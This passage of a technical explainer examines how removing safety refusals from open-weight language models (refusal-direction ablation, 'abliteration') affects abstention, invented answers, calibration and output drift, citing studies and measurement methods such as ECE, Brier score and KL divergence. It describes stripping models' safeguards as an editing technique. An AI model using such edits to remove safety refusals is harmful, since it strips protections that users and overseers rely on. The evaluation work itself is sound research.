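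The other two models were harder to push into answering. Gemma still declined at least 26 of 30 questions under moderate pushes. Llama declined 12 of 15 under the strongest push, but this result is hard to interpret because the push was about eight times as large as the model's own activity. In one of the three failures, Llama had first answered that it wasn't aware of a Marvel film (the correct answer was *Deadpool & Wolverine*), and then named *X-Men '97*, a television series. The worst case is therefore fairly realistic for Qwen3-1.7B if an edit suppresses abstention as strongly as these pushes did, but less realistic for Gemma and Llama.

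### Does removing safety refusals also remove abstention?

Kazei's pushes followed a direction found from factual questions, and Kazei states that the experiments did not test whether it coincides with the direction found from harmful requests.

Itai and colleagues compared them in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They built three sets of matched questions, and in each pair only one question was a reason to abstain:

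- *Ambiguity:* When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? The matched question specifies the 2006 film.
- *Missing knowledge:* Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist? The matched question is about *Pride and Prejudice*.
- *Harm:* a request for a lock-picking tutorial, matched with one for a tutorial on planning meals.

They then computed a direction from 64 pairs of each kind. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine was 0.19 between the missing-knowledge and harm directions, 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm. All three cosines are above chance, so the directions share a small component.

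Even with this small overlap, pushing along the harm direction changed how often Qwen3-4B abstained on the other two kinds of question, and pushing against it produced the invented actress described earlier. Pushing against the ambiguity direction reduced abstention about unknown things but barely affected safety refusals. In one case, the model had correctly said that a country called Pineworth doesn't exist, but after this push it credited Pineworth's national anthem to Stephen R. Donaldson, a real novelist. Random pushes had no clear effect, although the researchers ran that control only once.

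Itai and colleagues show these effects only as curves and give no number for how much abstention about fictional things fell when they pushed against the harm direction. Their judge model also recorded only whether an answer was an abstention, not whether it was correct. That matters less for questions about things that don't exist, because any answer that accepts the premise is invented. A bigger limitation is that they computed the harm direction from carefully matched pairs. Pushes of the same strength had smaller effects when they computed directions in the usual way, from unrelated collections of prompts, so an ordinary edit may disturb abstention less than these experiments suggest.

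Son and colleagues, who found much higher cosines, also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. A classifier trained only to separate sensitive requests from acceptable ones could also separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on unanswerable and answerable questions was much worse at separating sensitive requests from acceptable ones, with 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. If the safety signal is the more general of the two, removing it could plausibly also make the models abstain less often.

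However, the prompts in that study may inflate the overlap. Some ask how to find somebody's phone number. The person doesn't exist in the unanswerable version, but a model might still decline partly because the request sounds like an invasion of privacy. Questions about who wrote a nonexistent novel don't have this problem, and they gave the lower cosine.

The experiment by Joad and colleagues comes closer to a real edit, because they deleted the safety direction instead of pushing against it. They had chosen the test prompts so that the original models refused only half of those that called for a refusal. After the deletion, the models still refused 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests, so they lost between none and two-fifths of their original refusals.

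If Qwen3-1.7B lost two-fifths of its 147 abstentions and each became an error, its wrong answers on ConfabQA would rise from 51.3 to about 59 percent, instead of 70 percent. This estimate is rough at best, since Joad and colleagues used larger models and had no separate category for unknown facts. They also found that the choice of prompts used to compute the direction matters. When they computed it from all 11 kinds of prompts and deleted it, refusals fell in every category. Two edited models that comply equally with harmful requests could therefore differ considerably in how often they still abstain when they do not know the answer.

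### Impossible coding requests

The same problem occurs in programming. A developer might ask a model to use a package (a ready-made library of code) that nobody has published. The right answer is that the package doesn't exist, but many models write code for it anyway. Attackers can exploit this by publishing malicious code under a name that models tend to make up.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 impossible programming requests and 91 similar ones that can be solved. Some of the impossible requests name a fictional package, while others ask for something mathematically impossible or include contradictory requirements. The paper counts an error as a hallucination, rather than an ordinary bug, if even a perfect debugger could not fix the code without replacing what it relies on. For example, a loop that stops one step too early is a bug, but importing a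 nonexistent package is a hallucination.

They tested 17 unedited open-weight models. Overall, the models invented something on 54 percent of the impossible requests and declined 31 percent. In the remaining 15 percent they gave a sound answer without declining, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. The four small models did worse:

| Model | Invented a solution | Declined | Invented something on a solvable request |
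|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66% | 20% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 69% | 18% | 4% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 84% | 5% | 12% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 90% | 3% | 16% |

The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so general caution doesn't explain their refusals. An edit that removed these refusals would therefore bring almost no benefit. It's unclear whether removing safety training would affect them, because "that package doesn't exist" is a correction and may not depend much on the signal behind "I can't help with that".

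A test of whether removing safety training makes a small model invent more answers should use requests that the original model sometimes handles correctly. All four small models invented something every time a request named a fictional JavaScript or Rust package, so an edited version couldn't do worse on those requests. Requests with a visible flaw leave more room to measure a loss. The models invented something on only 34 percent of a group of requests that included misspelled names and packages from the wrong programming language. The wording should also be the same for the original and edited models, since the small models invented solutions for 64 percent of requests presented as internal documentation but 43 percent of those from someone learning the language.

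About a fifth of the invented solutions included a warning that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible. Dasu and colleagues count these as hallucinations, reasonably, because the user still gets unusable code. But if the original model's answer includes a warning about a package it uses, and the edited model's answer uses the same package without the warning, the hallucination rate stays the same even though the user has lost the only hint that something is wrong. A tester should therefore count warnings separately and check them by hand, because the judge model's labels matched human labels on 94 percent of outcomes but only 67 percent of finer details, such as whether an answer included a warning.

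### Testing an edited model directly

None of these studies counted a small model's invented answers before and after its safety training was removed. The July experiment on TruthfulQA came close, since much of the increase in false answers seemed to be invented detail, but its questions were about popular misconceptions. A direct test needs questions that the original model often declines to answer, along with some that it can answer, because otherwise a model that declined everything would look perfect.

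Popular trivia collections may not be suitable, because some models rarely abstain on them. In Kazei's tests on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, Llama 3.2 3B abstained 62.9 percent of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 1.7 percent. With 800 questions, Qwen would abstain about 14 times, too few to measure a partial loss. Running the original model first shows whether it abstains often enough for a set to be useful.

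In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguished two kinds of error in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it has often seen the two names together, or it may name a city for someone it has hardly any information about. The researchers found that the Chicago kind of error looks much like correct recall in the model's internal activity. When they trained models to decline to answer, the models learned to do so for 82 percent of errors about unfamiliar subjects but only 33 percent of errors like the Chicago one.

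Questions about little-known subjects are therefore more likely to show a model abstaining, and to show when it stops. Among the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers were errors caused by unfamiliarity with the subject. Questions about invented people and places should work at least as well, and they can be graded without an answer key. But a model that could learn to decline such questions may never have been trained to do so, as Qwen's confident answers about obscure films show.

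The most informative result is a table of how each answer changed from one model to the other. In this hypothetical example, both models answer the same 400 questions.

| Original answer | Edited: correct | Edited: abstained | Edited: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 114 | 0 | 6 | 120 |
| Abstained | 8 | 92 | 60 | 160 |
| Wrong | 6 | 4 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 128 | 96 | 176 | 400 |

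Wrong answers rise from 30 to 44 percent after the edit. Accuracy also rises, from 30 to 32 percent, so a conventional report would describe the edited model as slightly better. The results show no sign of lost knowledge, since six answers went from correct to wrong and six went from wrong to correct. Almost all of the new errors are in the middle row, where 60 abstentions became errors, while only four errors became abstentions. McNemar's formula gives 56² / 64 = 49 for that difference, which is far too large to be chance.

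The middle row also shows whether the original model's caution was justified. The edited model answered 68 questions that the original had declined, and got eight right. If it had got 50 right, the original would have been declining questions it could answer, and many users would reasonably prefer the edited version.

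## Measuring calibration and expressed confidence

If an edited model answers questions that the original model declined, it does less harm when it sounds unsure of its answers, because this warns users to check them. Accuracy scores don't show whether an edit has changed how unsure the model sounds, because they count confident and hesitant mistakes the same way.

### Three kinds of confidence

*Token probability* measures how much probability a model assigned to the words it wrote. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) average the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and convert the average back to a probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer's score is the cube root of their product, about 0.71.

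*Stated confidence* is a number that the model writes on request, such as "85 percent". *Hedging* is the use of words such as "probably" or "I think". A program can measure hedging by counting words from a list, or a second model can judge how sure the answer sounds.

Different measures of confidence can give different results for the same model. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model got 90.9 percent of 99 trivia questions right, and the confidence it stated with each answer closely matched its accuracy. But the probability it assigned afterwards to each answer being true averaged only 77.6 percent.

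Tao and colleagues compared all three measures in 80 unedited models on MMLU-Pro. Hedging, as judged by another model, was the best guide to which answers were right. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, often did little better than chance at signalling their mistakes. Their hedging scores were misleadingly high because the judge rated replies as uncertain when they ignored the instructions, and many of those replies were wrong. Editing that made a model worse at following instructions could therefore make it seem better at expressing doubt.

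### Two ways to score calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

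The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is calculated without bins. Lower values are better for both measures.

In this invented example, a model answers ten questions before and after two different edits. Its answers never change, only its confidence in them.

| | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
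|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on questions 1 to 5 (four right) | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Confidence on questions 6 to 10 (two right) | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Edit A makes the model overconfident. Its ECE is half of |0.80 − 0.95| plus half of |0.40 − 0.75|, or 0.25. Edit B makes the model give every answer the same confidence, 60 percent, which equals its accuracy. The ECE is therefore 0, the best possible score, even though the confidence no longer helps identify mistakes.

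AUROC, in the last row, measures that ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Edit A leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, while Edit B reduces it to 0.5.

The Brier score gets worse after both edits because it responds to both kinds of damage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a change in the score is therefore not evidence about calibration alone. The advantage of the Brier score is that a model can't improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 90 percent gives a worse score of 0.25.

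Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since chance alone produces some calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80 percent confidence to every answer, its measured ECE will average about 0.03 on tests of 100 answers and about 0.01 on tests of 1,000.

Abstention distorts the comparison too. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) warns that a model that answers only when it is sure will look better calibrated for that reason alone. Suppose an original model answers 80 of 100 questions with 80 percent confidence and gets 64 right, for an ECE of 0. An edited model gives the same answers to those 80 with the same confidence, but also answers the other 20 with 80 percent confidence and gets four right. Its ECE is 0.12. Users would face that overconfidence, but all of it comes from the 20 questions that the original model declined to answer.

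### Confidence in small models before any edit

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked 11 unedited models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from the harder part of ARC and from multiple-choice TruthfulQA. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
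|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |

Every model's median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 percent on both tests, regardless of its accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B looks well calibrated on ARC mainly because its accuracy there happens to be close to the confidence it would state anyway.

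An edit could worsen calibration by lowering accuracy, even if the model's stated confidence stays the same. If it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA by 4 points and stated confidence did not change, the expected calibration error (ECE) would rise from about 0.40 to 0.44. Someone who saw only the ECE might conclude that the edit had raised the model's confidence. A tester should report average confidence and accuracy alongside the ECE.

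Token probability is also a weak guide to correctness in at least one small model. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B's average token probability was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in wrong ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The five wrong answers with the highest averages were all at about 0.95. In one, the model named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt as chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974.

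One likely reason is that most words in an answer don't affect whether it is correct. Suppose a model writes a 12-token sentence in which the name has a probability of only 0.30 and the other 11 tokens have 0.99 each. The geometric mean is still 0.90. An uncertain token affects the average more in a short answer, and token-based scores seem to work better on short answers. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), one such score had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.89 for Qwen2.5-3B on short trivia answers. The models got only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions right, though, so both figures are very uncertain.

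A program that highlights low-probability answers from Qwen3-1.7B would therefore miss many mistakes and flag many correct answers. Reading the score as the chance that an answer is right would be even worse, because the scores averaged about 0.87 while the model answered 30 percent of the questions correctly. If the original model's token probabilities are this uninformative, an edit can't make them much less informative, so a test that finds no loss there isn't very reassuring.

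### Forecasts from edited models

Fafuła's main experiment, reported in July 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how safety removal affects expressed confidence. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' notes and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall in the coming week or weeks. It also stated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision. The experiment used four models, an original and an edited version from each of two families. Each model made five forecasts per company for 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 forecasts across the four models.

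Fafuła chose the task because predicting a share's direction over a week is close to a coin toss, so a consistent difference between two models is more likely to reflect their tendencies than their skill. Since the original models never refused this task, any change after the edit was a side effect.

| Change after refusal ablation | Gemma, 26B | Qwen, 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that were "up" | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
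| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | from 3.68 to 2.73 | from 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | from 0.79 to 2.18 | from 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Length of the sentence against the decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

The 95 percent confidence intervals for all these changes exclude zero. For optimism, they run from 8.5 to 16.0 points in Gemma and from 5.0 to 9.7 in Qwen. The Polish market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, because the original and edited models read the same material. The edited models were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen.

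A model can become more optimistic and less confident at the same time. The edited Gemma model predicted "up" more often, and although its average confidence barely changed, the share of its forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 percent. Its five forecasts for the same company and week agreed about as often as before, so the lower confidence did not make its decisions less stable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap between confidence and decisions in unedited models. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, the models' calibration held steady, but the models did not use their confidence to abstain when they should have.

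The measured change in hedging depends on which words count as hedges. Both edited models used fewer explicit words of uncertainty but more concessions. When the two lists are combined, the total falls by 1.17 words per 100 in Qwen but rises by 0.43 in Gemma.

Length may also account for some of the drop in Gemma. If the original model's sentence averaged 20 words, adding four words with no new expression of doubt would lower the rate from 3.68 to about 3.07 per 100 words, roughly two-thirds of the measured fall. The same calculation for Qwen gives 2.53, far above the 1.29 that Fafuła found, so the evidence that Qwen lost uncertainty words is stronger.

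### Which predictions held

Fafuła *preregistered* three predictions, meaning he recorded them before collecting the data. Preregistration prevents researchers from measuring many things and then claiming that whichever one changed was the one they had set out to study.

Fafuła correctly predicted that the edited models would be more optimistic. He also predicted that they would give fewer forecasts with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but this failed because such forecasts were at most 0.2 percent of the total in all four models. Gemma's share did not change, and Qwen's fell by a negligible 0.15 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.60, which Fafuła chose after seeing the data, Gemma's share changed in the opposite direction to his prediction.

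The third prediction was that the edited models would use fewer words expressing doubt. Fafuła had promised to finalize the list of words before the run but did so only afterwards, so he classes this result as exploratory. The opposite shifts in average confidence were not among the three predictions. In these two pairs, they are too consistent to be sampling noise, but they still need to be replicated.

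The experiment also has no random-direction control, so the shifts may not be specific to the refusal direction. One person made both edited models, so another editor's versions of the same two originals might behave differently.

### Why a shift in confidence is not a calibration score

A change of +0.109 in average confidence could make a model better or worse calibrated. If the model used to state 70 percent confidence on average, the change would almost remove its underconfidence if it was right 80 percent of the time, but would increase its overconfidence if it was right 50 percent of the time. Fafuła reports neither an ECE nor a Brier score, either of which would compare confidence with outcomes.

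The edited Qwen model may have become worse calibrated. Fafuła found no forecasting skill in any of the four models, and even before the edit, almost all of Qwen's forecasts had a confidence above 0.60. If about half of its forecasts were right at every level of confidence, its ECE would have risen by the full 0.109. But the market rose in 12 of the 18 weeks that Fafuła could score, so a more optimistic model may have been right more often by luck.

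Anyone could calculate both measures fairly easily, because Fafuła has released all the forecasts with their confidence values and share prices are public. The result would still be uncertain, because there are only 18 weeks of data.

It would also be weak evidence about the models that most people edit. Both the Gemma and the Qwen model are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token, about 4 billion in Gemma and 3 billion in Qwen. They can store more than a small model but do about as much computation per token. A *dense* model uses all its weights for every token, and it may express confidence differently. Tao and colleagues found that an unedited 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model had better-calibrated hedging than a dense Qwen model of almost the same total size.

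### The missing test on small models

No one appears to have published an ECE or a Brier score for a small model before and after its safety training was removed. The nearest evidence is the July forum post on TruthfulQA, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*. It measures entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one token and high when the probability is spread over many. After refusal ablation, the entropy of the models' written answers stayed within a few percent of the original models'. When the models compared a true answer with a false one, the ones that had lost accuracy also became slightly more decisive. That combination would tend to worsen calibration, but the post doesn't measure calibration, and its other limits apply here too.

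*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared how well uncensored models and more heavily safety-trained ones recognize hate speech. The uncensored models were less accurate, at 64.1 percent versus 69.0 percent, and both kinds were so overconfident that their stated certainty was not useful. Because the study compared models as people deploy them, the difference in accuracy may have causes other than safety removal.

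Two findings about ordinary training give reason to expect that removing safety training will affect calibration. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were better calibrated after chat training than before it, so undoing part of that training might worsen their calibration. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that when models trained further on material they already knew, their accuracy soon levelled off while their confidence kept rising. Training a model to comply with requests might have the same effect, particularly if the model already knows how to answer most of them.

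A direct test could use Shen's format, in which a model replies with a letter for its answer and a number for its confidence. The tester would give the original model and its edited version the same 1,000 or more questions, including some that the original usually gets wrong, and save both the token probabilities and the stated confidence. The tester could also collect written answers to the same questions to compare how the two models hedge.

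The order of the answer options needs checking first. Shen found that the correct answer came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions as his software presented them, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100 percent. After he shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8 percent. Without the shuffle, an edit that only changed a model's preference for the first letter would have looked like a change in accuracy and calibration.

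The tester would then compare average confidence, accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC on the questions for which both models gave a usable answer and confidence, and report how many questions each model failed to answer usably. This matters most for very small models, since Llama-3.2-1B gave a usable confidence in only 71.6 percent of Shen's cases. To see whether a difference in ECE could be due to chance, the tester can draw a few thousand random samples of the questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference for each. The middle 95 percent of the results is a confidence interval. A second run of the original model and a few random-direction controls would show how much the scores change when safety training is not removed.

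If the edited model is overconfident but its AUROC has not fallen, the damage is partly repairable. Shen used 200 questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a realistic chance of being right. This reduced Gemma-3-1B's ECE on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030. But the curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help if the edited model has become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

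Any such curve or cut-off has to be refitted after an edit. A clinic might send every answer with a stated confidence below 80 percent to a nurse. If its edited model states confidence 10.9 percentage points higher, as Fafuła's Qwen model did on average, an answer that used to come with 72 percent confidence now comes with 83 percent and no longer goes to the nurse.

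## Measuring drift in wording, meaning and coherence

An edited model can get as many answers right as the original and still write differently. For example, the changes in wording that Fafuła measured were not explained by edited models getting worse at following instructions.

The word "drift" has two meanings. An edited model may drift from its original, so that the two respond differently to the same prompt. Any model, edited or not, may also drift within one long answer, where it starts with facts and then makes errors.

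An edited model's answers can differ from the original's without being worse, since safety removal is supposed to change some answers and a reworded answer may be just as good. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, separates measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance from the original model. One of its distance measures is the share of answers that switch between right and wrong in either direction. McNemar's test uses the same switches. Other distance measures compare the two models' probabilities and need no answer key. Many people who publish edited models quote one of these as evidence that little has changed.

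### Two measures of distance

After reading a prompt, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the first token of the answer. *First-token KL divergence* compares these probabilities in the two models:

KL = sum over tokens *v* of *p*(*v*) × log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

Here *p* is the original model's probability and *q* is the edited model's. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural. Testers usually average it over about 100 harmless prompts.

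This measure ignores everything after the first token. If both models begin "The capital of Australia is", the divergence can be zero even though one continues with Canberra and the other with Sydney. The divergence can also be large when nothing important has changed. Suppose the original model opens with "Sure" 90 percent of the time and "Here" 10 percent, while the edited model opens with "Sure" 30 percent of the time and "Here" 70 percent. The divergence is 0.79 nats, although the answers that follow may be identical.

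*Teacher-forced divergence* covers whole answers. The original model writes an answer, and the edited model then assigns a probability to each of its tokens, always reading the original's text up to that point:

divergence = average over tokens *t* of (log *p*(*t*) − log *q*(*t*))

A value of 0.05 nats means the edited model typically assigns the original model's tokens about 95 percent of the probability the original assigned them.

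The edited model never writes anything in this test, so the test can't show what happens after the model picks a different word and has to continue from it. The test also counts a harmless rewording as distance. Young calculated the divergence from answers to 350 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. Nearly all his edited models refused fewer of these prompts than their originals did, so part of the divergence is the intended effect of the edit. A tester can avoid this by leaving out prompts that the original refused.

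### How a small divergence can hide a changed answer

Suppose a model chooses between a true answer and a false one, and an edit lowers the probability of the true answer from 0.55 to 0.45. The preferred answer flips, and with greedy decoding the model is now wrong. The KL divergence is only

0.55 × log(0.55 / 0.45) + 0.45 × log(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 0.02 nats

Young allowed up to 0.1 nats, five times as much, when he chose which version of each edited model to keep. Teacher-forced divergence responds more strongly to this one token, rising by 0.20 nats. But averaged over a 300-token answer in which nothing else changes, the rise is less than 0.001 nats.

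Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, explains why small KL divergence values can be misleading. Halving a small disturbance halves the shift in the gap between the two leading tokens and leaves about half of the changed choices, but it cuts KL divergence to roughly a quarter.

Felicio measured this in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, averaging KL over every token of a text instead of using only the first. The share of tokens for which the model's top choice changed was roughly the square root of KL times a multiplier that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.04 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from about 3 to 11 percent of top choices had changed.

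*Total variation* is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, or 0.10 in the example above. In Felicio's data it nearly equalled the share of changed choices, with a median ratio of 1.05.

Even an exact count of changed choices doesn't show how much they matter. Felicio compared two compressed copies of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that both had a divergence of 0.10 nats on arithmetic problems and nearly the same share of changed choices. One lost 33.3 percentage points on GSM8K, while the other gained 4.8. Neither copy had lost its safety training, and Felicio warns that the relationship needs checking again for further-trained models. But the edited 27-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar mismatch between drift and score, losing about 6 points on TruthfulQA with a drift of only 0.034 nats.

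### Do the measures track lost ability?

Young compared both measures with benchmark results across 56 edited models, most with 22 to 32 billion parameters. He used a rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Correlation with change in mean benchmark score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First-token KL | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.24 |
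| Teacher-forced divergence | −0.48 | −0.66 to −0.24 |

Models with higher teacher-forced divergence tended to lose more, but first-token KL did not predict the losses. The two models with the largest losses, 21.4 and 8.1 points, had first-token KL of 0.061 and 0.085, both below the limit of 0.1.

That limit probably explains part of the near-zero correlation. Young's selected models had KL values between about 0.02 and 0.1, too close together for the measure to separate them. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a report from Abliterlitics, an independent project that tests edited models, covers a much wider range. It tests 12 modified versions of a 12-billion-parameter Google model, with first-token KL between 0.05 and 2.28. The rank correlation between KL and the change on MMLU-Pro, calculated here from the published figures, is about −0.7. A very high first-token KL is therefore good evidence of damage,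 but a low one is only weak evidence that the model is intact.

Teacher-forced divergence is a better guide, but still a rough one. In Young's study, an edited 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had a divergence of 0.161 nats and gained 0.2 points on average, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model with a divergence of only 0.055 lost 4.2. Across the edited versions of his two small models, divergence ranged from 0.009 to 0.093. The version of the 4-billion-parameter model with the highest divergence also lost the most, 1.6 points, but the 7-billion-parameter version with the highest divergence gained 0.5. Both changes are close to the noise level.

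Software faults can also produce alarmingly high KL values. Young first measured a KL of 0.40 to 0.49 for five edited copies of a Gemma 2 model. The program that saved the copies had dropped a setting from their configuration files, so they ran different calculations from the original. With the setting restored and the weights unchanged, the values fell to between 0.07 and 0.11.

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a companion report on a smaller model, describes a worse case, in which outdated reference data from the original model made a value of about 0.002 appear as 1.2. Abliterlitics also compared its measurements with figures posted by publishers of edited models. One posted figure was 89 times too low and another 33 times too high, probably because the publishers had used different prompts or formulas. Such figures can't be compared between publishers. Comparing the original model with itself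 is a simple way to check the software, since the result should be almost zero.

### Loops, empty answers and answers that never end

Neither measure requires the edited model to write more than one token, so both can miss a model that returns nothing or repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. Abliterlitics counted these failures in full answers. Its smaller model has about 4.5 billion parameters, or about 8 billion with its embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers. The report covers 23 modified versions, and these five show the range of results. The last two columns count answers to 400 harmful requests, each limited to 8,096 tokens.

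| First-token KL | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Empty answers | Cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | +0.1 | +0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.015 | +0.1 | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.052 | −11.2 | −26.5 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.054 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.10 | −11.7 | −20.9 | 24 | 39 |

The original model left no answers empty and never hit the limit. The version in the last row lost 20.9 points on GSM8K and left 24 answers empty. All 24 were replies to harmful requests, so they don't explain the arithmetic loss. That loss is mostly real, since the score still drops 17 points under a rule that accepts a number anywhere in the answer.

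The two versions with KL of 0.052 and 0.054 had drifted about equally far by that measure, yet one lost 11.2 points on MMLU-Pro and the other lost 0.5. The version that lost more had undergone further training as well as refusal removal. Most of its 26.5-point loss on GSM8K comes from formatting, because the loss falls to 7 points under the lenient scoring rule. Formatting can't explain its loss on MMLU-Pro, since that test was scored only from the probabilities of the answer options.

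A model can hit the length limit without looping. Models write more when they comply than when they refuse, so an edited model will give longer answers to harmful requests even if it is coherent. Compliance alone is a poor explanation for hitting the limit here, because one version complied with all 400 requests and never hit it. Harmless prompts would make a cleaner test.

Many of the edits did little damage. Of the 19 versions that people had edited to remove refusals, some of which they then trained further, 14 scored slightly above the original on GSM8K. Gains that small may be noise, since two of the 19 had identical weights and their scores still differed by almost half a point.

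Unfinished reasoning explains much of the apparent loss in arithmetic in the tests of the 12-billion-parameter model, which reasons before it answers. The original model ran out of tokens on 100 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. It scored 82.0 percent on the full set and 88.7 percent on the problems it finished.

| First-token KL | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K problems unfinished | GSM8K, all problems | GSM8K, finished problems only |
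|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | −0.2 | 105 (8.0%) | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.181 | −6.2 | 110 (8.3%) | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| 0.193 | −0.2 | 110 (8.3%) | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.843 | −5.6 | 317 (24.0%) | −15.1 | −0.7 |
| 2.279 | −22.4 | 504 (38.2%) | −28.8 | −2.7 |

The most damaged version failed to finish 38 percent of the problems. Its 28.8-point loss shrinks to 2.7 points when only finished problems count, and Abliterlitics concludes that its arithmetic is largely preserved. That conclusion may be too generous, because the edited model finished only 815 problems while the original finished 1,219. If the edited model got stuck mainly on hard problems, the ones it finished were easier. A fair comparison would use only the problems that both models finished. Failing to stop was evidently not the edited model's only problem, since it also lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro, where it could not loop because the test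 used only the probabilities of the answer options.

Some prompts also shifted far more than others, which raised its average KL. The mean over the 100 prompts was 2.28 nats, but the median was 0.58. Publishing both figures is useful, as is reading the answers to the prompts that shifted most.

Blank answers can also come from the test software. In the tests of the smaller model, 108 of the original's 400 answers were initially blank because requests to the server had failed without an error message. In an early GSM8K run, 92 percent of the 12-billion-parameter model's answers were blank because the worked examples sent it into loops and a stop marker cut off its reasoning. If the original model suddenly stops answering, the test is the first thing to check.

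Breakdown seems to be rare in screened models. Young used a program to flag answers that were empty, repetitive or mostly unprintable, and it flagged at most 0.6 percent of the answers from any original or main edited model. A tester can do the same and also record whether each answer ended by itself.

### From fact to error within one answer

A long answer can stay fluent and still go wrong partway through. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, call this *semantic drift* and define a score for it. They split a text into single facts, label each one true or false, and look for the point that best divides a mostly true beginning from a mostly false end:

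score = highest value, over all split points, of ½ × (share of true facts before the split + share of false facts after it)

For example, a biography might have ten facts, of which the first four are true, the next two false, the seventh true and the last three false. The best split comes after the fourth fact. All four facts before the split are true and five of the six after it are false, so the score is ½ × (1 + 0.83), or about 0.92.

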